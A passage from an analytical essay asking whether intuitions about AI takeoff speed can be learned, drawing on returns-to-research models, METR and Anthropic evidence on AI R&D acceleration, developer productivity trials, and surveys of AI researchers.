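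Suppose λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes 6 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, β is 0.5 and each doubling is about 7 percent shorter than the last. With *r* = 0.8, β is 0.75 and each doubling is about 11 percent longer.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months if *r* = 1.2 | Months if *r* = 0.8 |
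|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Fifth | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 3.2 | 15.3 |
| All ten together | about 45 | about 100 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and it matters a great deal whether they take four years or eight. But the first two doublings take 11.6 months in the four-year case and 12.7 in the eight-year case. Someone who worked through that year would remember two doublings of about six months each, whichever value of *r* was true.

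Measurements would hardly help either. The range that Tadepalli uses for recent progress in software efficiency corresponds to doubling times of 4 to 20 months, which is too wide for anyone to detect a difference of one month.

Many engineers must have noticed that each improvement takes more work than the last, but they can't conclude from this alone that self-improvement must fade. In the model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, which is true in both the accelerating case (β = 0.5) and the slowing one (β = 0.75).

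The model can't be right forever. With *r* = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 90 months. Real software would reach some limit first, so *r* would have to fall at some point, but past data give little indication of when.

### Current estimates of the returns parameter

Tadepalli estimated *r* from recent history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency on a fixed set of tasks had risen about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff at leading AI companies had grown about 2.4-fold a year. In logarithms, these are growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. At that value, doubling the cumulative research effort would make software about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

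Other researchers have applied similar methods to different data. Tadepalli compares the new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, Ho and Whitfill, and Eth and Davidson.

| Researchers | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
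| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which gives some support to people who expect acceleration. But four of the six ranges run from below 1 to above it, and the two computer vision estimates and the chess estimate concern fields that may differ from current AI research. The inputs are also uncertain. Tadepalli's preferred measure of efficiency comes from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It covers few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates based on the cost of training.

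Even a well-established value of *r* above 1 would not settle how fast takeoff would be. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about 1.5 years. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, a tenfold increase takes nearly seven years. The speed also depends on λ and the length of the first doubling, so two people could agree that *r* is 1.2 and still disagree about whether takeoff would be abrupt.

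Tadepalli also argues that a single *r* leaves out an important factor, the capability of each AI researcher. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of an AI researcher, but copies can't do work that is beyond every one of them. No number of first-year computer science students, for instance, could do the work of one outstanding AI researcher. Tadepalli therefore requires two kinds of return to be above 1. The first is the return to efficiency, estimated at 1.07. The second is the return to capability, which depends on how quickly AI takes over the research tasks that people still do. Tadepalli estimated this return at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

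Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. In 49 percent of them, both returns were above 1. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing which unknowns matter. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. So at least in this model, the outcome depends most on a quantity that even specialists with data can't estimate precisely, and it is hard to see how anyone could have learned it by feel.

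### Whether computing power gets in the way

AI research needs both labour and computing power to run experiments, so a vast number of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power. How much this would matter depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. When it is close to zero, extra labour is useless without more computing power, just as extra bicycle frames are useless without more wheels. When it is high, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

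In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used records from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, or how easily labour can replace computing power. In their main model, labour replaced computing power easily, so AI researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. In an alternative model, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The elasticity was then near zero, so extra researchers would achieve little unless computing power grew as well. The same records therefore led to opposite conclusions, depending on the assumption about experiment size.

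People who worked at these companies face the same difficulty. They know what it is like to wait for chips, and many may have a good sense of which experiments are worth the wait. But the companies were adding staff and chips at the same time, so employees had little chance to see what happens when research labour grows a thousandfold and computing power doesn't. AI researchers might get around the shortage by choosing experiments much more carefully, or they might soon run out of useful things to do between experiments.

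Tadepalli leaves this problem out of the model and counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, so the 49 percent figure rests on the assumption that experiments never become the bottleneck. Training time could also limit acceleration. In the worked example with *r* = 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 3.2 months, about as long as a large training run takes now. Further acceleration would require shorter runs or ways to improve a model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues think both are possible but are unsure how far either can go.

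### Feedback from 2026

The case that intuitions about takeoff speed can be learned from experience has become stronger in the past year, because AI has begun to do a substantial part of AI research. People can now observe how this affects progress instead of having to imagine it.

According to Kinniment and colleagues, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to AI agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that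 they failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model.

The most direct evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This is an example of good feedback, because an expert made a numerical prediction and found out within a year that it was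 probably too low.

But few people can learn from the details of the assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even those who saw everything found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Nobody can settle the matter by comparing the company with itself doing the same research without AI, and METR has found that developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

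It is also unclear how well the tests reflect real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Naam acknowledges objections, such as that employees may have given the agents impossible tasks or that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Still, the gap is so large that someone who had learned about AI only from the tests could badly misjudge how much research it can do.

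METR's own results suggest the same. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires research judgement, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check each answer, but this is harder when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was good. Slow and unclear feedback makes research judgement hard for people to learn, and it may make it hard for AI to learn too.

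OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a companion report from September, cautions against treating the company's activity as a measure of its progress. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Success rates are also hard to extrapolate. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months, but it can't double twice more without passing 100 percent.

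### What recent data can teach about later stages

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model depends on how soon AI automates research, tried to work out which beliefs the METR assessment should change. He divides self-improvement into a three-stage loop. More capable AI supplies more research labour. More labour adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power. More effort produces more capable AI.

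Davidson learned most about the supply of labour. A moderate increase in capability had greatly increased the amount of useful research labour, so this part of the loop was much stronger than Davidson had thought.

The evidence on computing power was more limited. Growth in computing power had not accelerated, yet progress had roughly doubled in speed. According to Davidson, this rules out the view, held by some economists, that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. A shortage of chips could still start to matter later, which Davidson had always considered more likely. Some improvements may also work only in larger training runs than any company has yet attempted.

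Davidson changed views only a little on the last part of the loop, from effort to capability, which *r* describes. Some of the recent acceleration happened because a new training method, reinforcement learning, had made progress easier for a while. An observer who credited all of the acceleration to AI researchers would overestimate their contribution, but attributing it all to the new method would mean concluding that research effort yields more progress than expected. Either way, we can learn little from a single burst of progress about returns several doublings later.

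Davidson concluded that full automation of AI research would come much sooner than expected, but that the case for an intelligence explosion afterwards had become only moderately stronger and it "still could go either way". People therefore learned much more in 2026 about when full automation would arrive than about how fast takeoff would be. Someone surprised by how quickly AI has improved may still feel that everything about AI will now happen faster.

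In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, because in most of them capability already grows fast enough and the doubt is about efficiency. If Naam is right that horizons on real research are much shorter and grow more slowly, capability might matter more than Tadepalli found. But a person could follow METR's chart for years, become very good at predicting it, and still know little about whether self-improvement would accelerate.

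Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, since estimates of *r* depend on this. They also propose tracking how fast software becomes more efficient. With these data, judgements about diminishing returns might eventually become more like judgements about trends.

### Above human level

Nobody has comparable data for AI that is better than people at research, because every measurement so far comes from a period in which AI did part of the work and people directed it. In September 2026, people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In place of data, the growth model assumes that λ and β stay constant after AI takes over the research. This may be reasonable, but nobody has been able to test it.

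Some of the measurements would stop working just when people most needed them. METR expresses a time horizon in the hours that a skilled person needs for a task, so it has no such figure for tasks that no person can do. ErnestScribbler notes that METR has already had to rely on rough estimates for tasks at which none of its human testers succeeded.

Games such as chess and Go, where AI has passed the best human players, give some idea of what progress above human level can look like. Go programs went from losing to professionals to beating the best within a few years. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn the result of each one immediately. AI research is partly like this, since a computer can check whether a new method trains a model faster. It also involves choices whose value becomes clear only after a long time, and it is an open question which part would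 determine how fast research progresses.

Intuitions about recursive self-improvement rest on imagination, and they can change without any new experience. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* describes once finding it plausible that an AI able to modify itself would suddenly start to improve much faster, then realizing on reflection that such an AI would still have to find out which modifications help. Similarly, a person with perfect tools for brain surgery wouldn't know which neurons to change. The paper also notes that AI, like people, would rarely get feedback on very long-term plans. These are good arguments for a gradual takeoff, although the paper acknowledges that they don't address a steady acceleration driven by automated researchers.

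A fire commander learns from hundreds of fires, but even a forecaster who lived through a complete takeoff would have only one case to learn from.

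## What machine learning engineers learn from daily feedback

Machine learning engineers have never seen a takeoff either, but parts of their daily work on AI meet the conditions for skilled intuition. If their skill carries over to takeoff, the third premise of the argument against takeoff intuitions is false, at least for them. One way to test the premise is to work out what engineers should be good at, given the feedback they get, then check whether they are good at it and how far the skill extends.

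### Feedback at three speeds

Engineers get their fastest feedback while a model trains. The engineer plots the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The curve should fall steeply at first and then flatten. A sudden spike suggests a fault; the program may be adjusting the model too much at each step. The engineer changes a setting, restarts the run and sees within hours whether the curve looks right. Crashes give even quicker feedback, because the error message often points to the faulty line of code. Over a few years, an engineer sees a great many curves and bugs.

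Some of this feedback is misleading. If test questions have leaked into the training data, the model scores well without becoming more capable, and the engineer may credit whatever they changed last. Other bugs make a model slightly worse without stopping the run, so nobody notices them for weeks.

Testing a research idea properly usually takes weeks or months, because someone has to write the code, find good settings and compare the result with a strong rival method. When the results are poor, the researcher often can't tell whether the idea or the implementation was at fault. Researchers also rarely learn whether the ideas they dropped would have worked.

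Research directions, such as developing a new training method, can take years to succeed or fail, and researchers can pursue only a few in a career. By the time the outcome is known, computing power has grown and other groups have joined in, so even a clear success may be weak evidence that the original judgement was good.

Research taste is the ability to choose well among ideas and directions. Based on the two conditions for skilled intuition, we should expect engineers to be very good at diagnosing a training run, modestly good at choosing between ideas, and poor at choosing directions. They should be worst at questions where they never see the alternative, such as how fast they would have worked without AI. Researchers have directly tested two of these abilities, choosing between ideas and judging how AI affects one's own speed.

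### Choosing between research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested research taste with pairs of ideas from conference papers. Each paper had compared its two ideas on at least three standard tests, and the task was to pick the idea that had won on more of them. One pair consisted of two ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules.

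The study recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They judged 45 pairs on five topics, with five specialists per topic. About two thirds had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

The five specialists' majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent), no better than tossing a coin. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained for the task was right for 29 (64.4 percent).

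With so few pairs, someone tossing a coin would get between 16 and 29 right about 95 percent of the time. The specialists may therefore have some skill that the test didn't detect, and luck may explain part of the model's lead. Wen and colleagues also report a higher human score, 60 percent, which counts only the best specialist on each topic, but they chose those specialists by their answers to these same pairs. If all 25 specialists had tossed coins, choosing the luckiest on each topic would have given about 69 percent.

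The evidence that the task is learnable is much firmer, because the trained model was right on 77 percent of a larger set of 1,585 pairs. Before this training, GPT-4.1 scored only about 52 percent, even though its earlier training data included an enormous amount of writing about AI and it could look up related papers. It improved after Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 older pairs labeled with the winners, so general knowledge of the field was not enough without practice on known outcomes. A human researcher who tested one pair of ideas every two weeks would need about 230 years to see 6,000 results.

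Smaller models can also learn to predict research success. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained some on results from public leaderboards, and they did at least as well as the leading general-purpose models.

Like the neonatal nurses who couldn't say how they recognised an infection, the trained model did well without giving reasons. It had learned only which idea in each pair had won. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it did no better than chance, possibly because the reasoning it learned from was unsound. The human specialists relied on at least one bad cue. They often chose the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost.

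The test differed from an engineer's daily work in ways that may have hidden real skill. The specialists read summaries of other people's ideas and couldn't run quick experiments. Every idea had been good enough to appear in a paper, so the test left out the hopeless ones that an experienced researcher rejects at a glance. Much of research taste may consist of such rejections, or of knowing what will work in one's own code. But such skill would be narrow. If it doesn't extend from a researcher's own projects to a colleague's on the same topic, there is little reason to expect it to extend to research that AI systems conduct many times faster than today's.

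### A trial of AI coding tools

Many engineers also have a strong sense of how much AI speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested that sense in a randomised trial for METR. They recruited 16 software developers who had worked on large public projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI for each task. The tasks took two hours on average, and developers who used AI mostly worked with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

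Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, some of them at leading AI companies, to predict the outcome, and paid them more for accurate answers. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Length of a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
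| Machine learning specialists' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

AI had slowed the developers down, but after finishing the tasks they still believed it had sped them up. Yet they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, so their expertise was fractionated even within a single two-hour task. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. They had finished many tasks in the same code and seen how long each one took. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had never been able to learn from experience how much AI helped or hurt.

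The developers recorded the task times themselves, but the slowdown became visible only when the researchers averaged over tasks randomly assigned to one condition or the other. Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistaken impression. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said the work took less effort, and they may have mistaken that for working faster.

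The machine learning specialists did no better than the economists, although they presumably knew much more about how the models worked. This supports the third premise, since knowing how to build AI didn't help them predict how AI would affect other people's work.

The trial was small, and the developers in it knew their projects so well that AI could help them relatively little. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI would slow people down in other settings, or that later models would do the same. Still, the result shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether a tool is helping them.

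### Measuring the effect of newer models

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February (METR 2026), the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. AI had probably begun to speed developers up, although both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

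METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than it measured, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made recruiting harder.

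The second trial produced no new figure for how much faster the developers felt, so it can't show whether the gap between felt and measured speed has closed. The refusals also make the underlying problem worse, because people who never work without AI have no recent experience to compare with. As AI becomes more useful, its users therefore have less chance to learn how much it helps.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the refusals by comparing two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows how much one change of model can matter on one task, but it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without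 AI.

There is much more evidence on how fast people feel they work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who had programmed for an average of 12 years. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on how METR phrased the question. Both answers could be right, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, even if the chart adds little to the project.

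METR had reasons to doubt the larger claims. It examined seven people who said, in answer to at least two questions, that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. Two of them had published some of the work, and METR was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents also estimated that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were different people doing different work, so the figures don't strictly conflict.

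METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, and METR leans slightly towards thinking that this made their answers more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious. Mowshowitz says METR's team did not expect the substantial acceleration it later found at Anthropic, which is some evidence of excessive caution. The staff may still have been applying a lesson that was correct for the tools of early 2025 but had since gone out of date. Shanteau found that experts tend to do poorly when the thing they judge keeps changing, and AI tools change every few months.

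### Reports from inside Anthropic

Staff at AI companies use the newest models most heavily, so their impressions of speed should be the best informed. But when METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of only one study, the trial by Becker and colleagues, that had compared felt and measured effects in the same people. For company staff, the closest substitute is to compare surveys of Anthropic employees with figures on how much code they produce.

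In November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold speed-up with Claude Opus 4.5, as wunan noted on the forum LessWrong. Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected the reports were inflated. By March 2026, the median employee in an Anthropic survey reported four times as much output. METR (2026) had reviewed the company's use of an earlier staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

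Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Suppose that researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and that AI doesn't help with the other half of their work. If code output rises by a factor *M*, a standard economic model gives

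increase in research output = *M*^0.5

For *M* = 8, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time away from coding. Eight times as much code then implies that AI made coding about 23 times as fast and that researchers now spend only 17 percent of their time on it, and research output rises by a factor of 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, AI made coding about 4.8 times as fast, researchers spend 83 percent of their time on it, and research output rises by a factor of 2.91.

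Kwa also gives code output for the two previous quarters. Applying the same formula to those figures allows a rough comparison with what staff reported.

| Period | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Research output from the formula | Median staff report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 2× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 4× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | No figure |

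The staff reports are higher in both periods, and the gap is wider in the second. However, the two surveys asked different groups of people, and the formula leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. For the March figure of four to be right, AI would have had to make that other work about 2.8 times as productive. This seems unlikely, because Anthropic said in April that AI was mainly speeding up engineering and doing less for research judgement.

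The formula could also overstate the gain. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code in the same way, the real gain is smaller. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

Even researchers who judged their own speed accurately could not tell from it alone how fast AI is progressing, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that progress rises with research labour to the power of 0.55. By that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. If they were four times as productive, the factor would be 2.1, yet Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its pace. A researcher who feels four times as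 fast and concludes that AI is advancing four times as fast has probably overestimated both their own speedup and its effect on progress.

### Information and intuition

Engineers at leading companies might reply that outsiders aren't qualified to correct them. They use models months before the public can, and they have watched their companies develop several generations of models.

Events in 2026 partly support the engineers' intuitions. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, progress appeared to be about 1.9 times as fast as before. People at the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, while Greenblatt, who works outside them, had expected much less acceleration.

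Anthropic's own estimate held up well. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the document, the company put the factor just below two and said it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

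According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

Better information and better intuition can both make someone's forecasts more accurate. A card player who has glimpsed an opponent's hand will bet well, but any other player who saw the same cards could too. Once outsiders have the same information as insiders, the insiders' advantage should disappear unless they also have better intuition.

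Much of engineers' advantage in predicting how soon AI will automate AI research seems to have come from having more information. The public version of METR's assessment was enough for Davidson, an outside theorist who hadn't worked at Anthropic, to see what the data implied, and he substantially revised his views within a week of the assessment.

Interpreting the data is a better test of intuition, and insiders seem to have struggled with that too. METR reports that Anthropic's researchers, like METR's, were very uncertain about what the confidential evidence implied. If years inside a laboratory had taught them to recognise how a burst of AI progress will continue, they could have used that ability here. Some insiders may still read such evidence slightly better than outsiders do. Testing this would require giving both groups the same confidential data and scoring their forecasts.

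Engineers who have watched several generations of models have real experience, but only of a few cases, and people directed the research in all of them. Outsiders eventually see most of the same models, but they rarely hear about the failed training runs and abandoned ideas that insiders see. Knowing about these failures can improve a debate about takeoff, because engineers can explain which steps tend to go wrong and others can judge whether faster AI research would remove the problem.

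Information also goes out of date, whereas a skill might last for years. An engineer's account of what unreleased models can do is, like a witness's report, valuable evidence while it is recent. Someone who left a leading company in early 2025 last saw its internal models when the best public ones could handle tasks of about an hour. They may still be as confident about takeoff, but what they saw is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

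## What AI researchers believe about an intelligence explosion, and why they differ

Even if no single engineer has seen enough to judge takeoff, the profession as a whole might know something, and agreement among its members would be some evidence that it does. Weather forecasters who look at the same charts give similar forecasts because they have learned the same patterns. But people also agree because they read the same papers or work for the same employer, so the value of their agreement depends on what produced it. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if one researcher gives an intelligence explosion a 10 percent chance and another gives it 90 percent, they can't both be reading the same evidence correctly.

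### The survey of AI authors

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on what AI researchers believe. It reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey team invited about 20,000 people, offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 15 percent responded. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so about 300 people answered each question on an intelligence explosion. Earlier rounds in 2016 and 2022 used nearly identical questions.

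One of these questions presented the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in those systems will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Under this argument, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents chose one of five ranges for the chance that the argument was broadly correct.

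The other two questions, as worded in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), asked what would follow "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. One asked how likely global technological improvement was to increase dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of that point. The other asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same periods, meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper.

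| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technology improves dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technology improves dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

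The last question comes closest to asking about takeoff speed. The median researcher considered a takeoff within two years unlikely but possible, and one within thirty years somewhat more likely than not. However, both periods are counted from high-level machine intelligence, which is a late starting point because it requires machines that surpass people at everything from surgery to wiring a house. If AI automates AI research first, much of the takeoff could happen before then.

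Respondents also judged how much AI progress depends on research effort. In 2022, the median respondent thought that half as much effort over the previous decade would have meant 25 percent less progress. If progress rises with effort to the power λ, then

0.5^λ = 0.75, so λ ≈ 0.42

With this exponent, research effort would have to rise about 260-fold to make AI progress ten times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it would have to rise about 66-fold. Vast numbers of AI systems doing research might supply either increase, so the answer is compatible with even odds on an explosion. But Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0 or 100 percent.

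### Stable medians and lasting disagreement

The full range of answers to the question about the explosion argument, which AI Impacts gives for the first two rounds, suggests that researchers don't have settled knowledge, even though the medians hardly moved for seven years.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 25% of respondents | 20% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 26% |
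| 41–60% | 22% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 26% |
| 81–100% | 12% | 7% |

Only about a fifth of respondents chose the middle range, but the median fell there because the rest were on either side of it. In a field with settled knowledge, most people would give similar answers, but these researchers disagreed about as widely in 2022 as they had in 2016. The share who chose one of the two extreme ranges fell from 37 to 27 percent, yet the median didn't change. The ranges are wide, and people who type in a percentage favour round numbers such as 10 or 20, so a median can stay the same while many people change their minds.

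Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive suggest that their beliefs about AI respond to at least some evidence. The year by which they gave it a 50 percent chance moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 survey rounds, but fell to 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They now expected AI to match people sooner, but their view of what would happen next stayed the same.

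That may have been reasonable rather than stubborn. The new chatbots were evidence about when advanced AI would arrive, but before 2024 no AI system did a substantial share of AI research, so researchers had hardly any new evidence about takeoff speed. It also means that their views on takeoff did not come from experience of it.

The events of 2026 provide a better test. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and if researchers answered the same questions now and gave the same medians, it would be harder to excuse them. A fourth round took place in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the answers would predate that evidence anyway. Asking the same people again would be especially useful, because it can show whether individuals change their minds even when the median stays the same. AI Impacts did this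 in 2022 with researchers who had taken part in earlier surveys.

### How wording changes the answers

Elsewhere in the survey, small changes in a question had large effects on the answers. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The 50 percent dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The gap exceeded 60 years in all three rounds.

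Forecasts also depended on whether respondents were asked for dates or probabilities. Half gave the number of years until machines would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, and Grace and colleagues used those answers to work out a 50 percent date. That date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

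Some answers are also hard to reconcile. In the 2025 journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues show that respondents expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable later than surgery, and later than when machines could do every task, even though AI research consists of tasks. This matters for takeoff because the explosion argument depends on AI doing the research.

Respondents in 2022 also gave a higher median probability to human extinction or disempowerment caused by a *failure to control* AI (10 percent) than to the same outcome from AI advances of any kind (5 percent). The first is a special case of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that chance might explain the difference, but the same gap appeared in the larger 2023 survey.

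Even the meaning of a published figure can depend on the wording. *Introducing LEAP*, a post about a newer panel of experts, reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After a reader objected, the organisers reworded this to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to call progress rapid. These claims differ because someone might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

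A nurse who recognises an infection would give much the same answer however a colleague worded the question, because the signs bring the answer to mind. People without a ready answer have to construct one, and they may use whatever the question makes them think of. The researchers' median answers about an intelligence explosion could be sensitive to wording in this way, since one of the questions includes an argument for an explosion and none against it.

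The median respondent took about 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, and only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The survey is therefore a fairly good record of the profession's intuitions about takeoff, but a poor guide to what researchers would conclude after studying the subject.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

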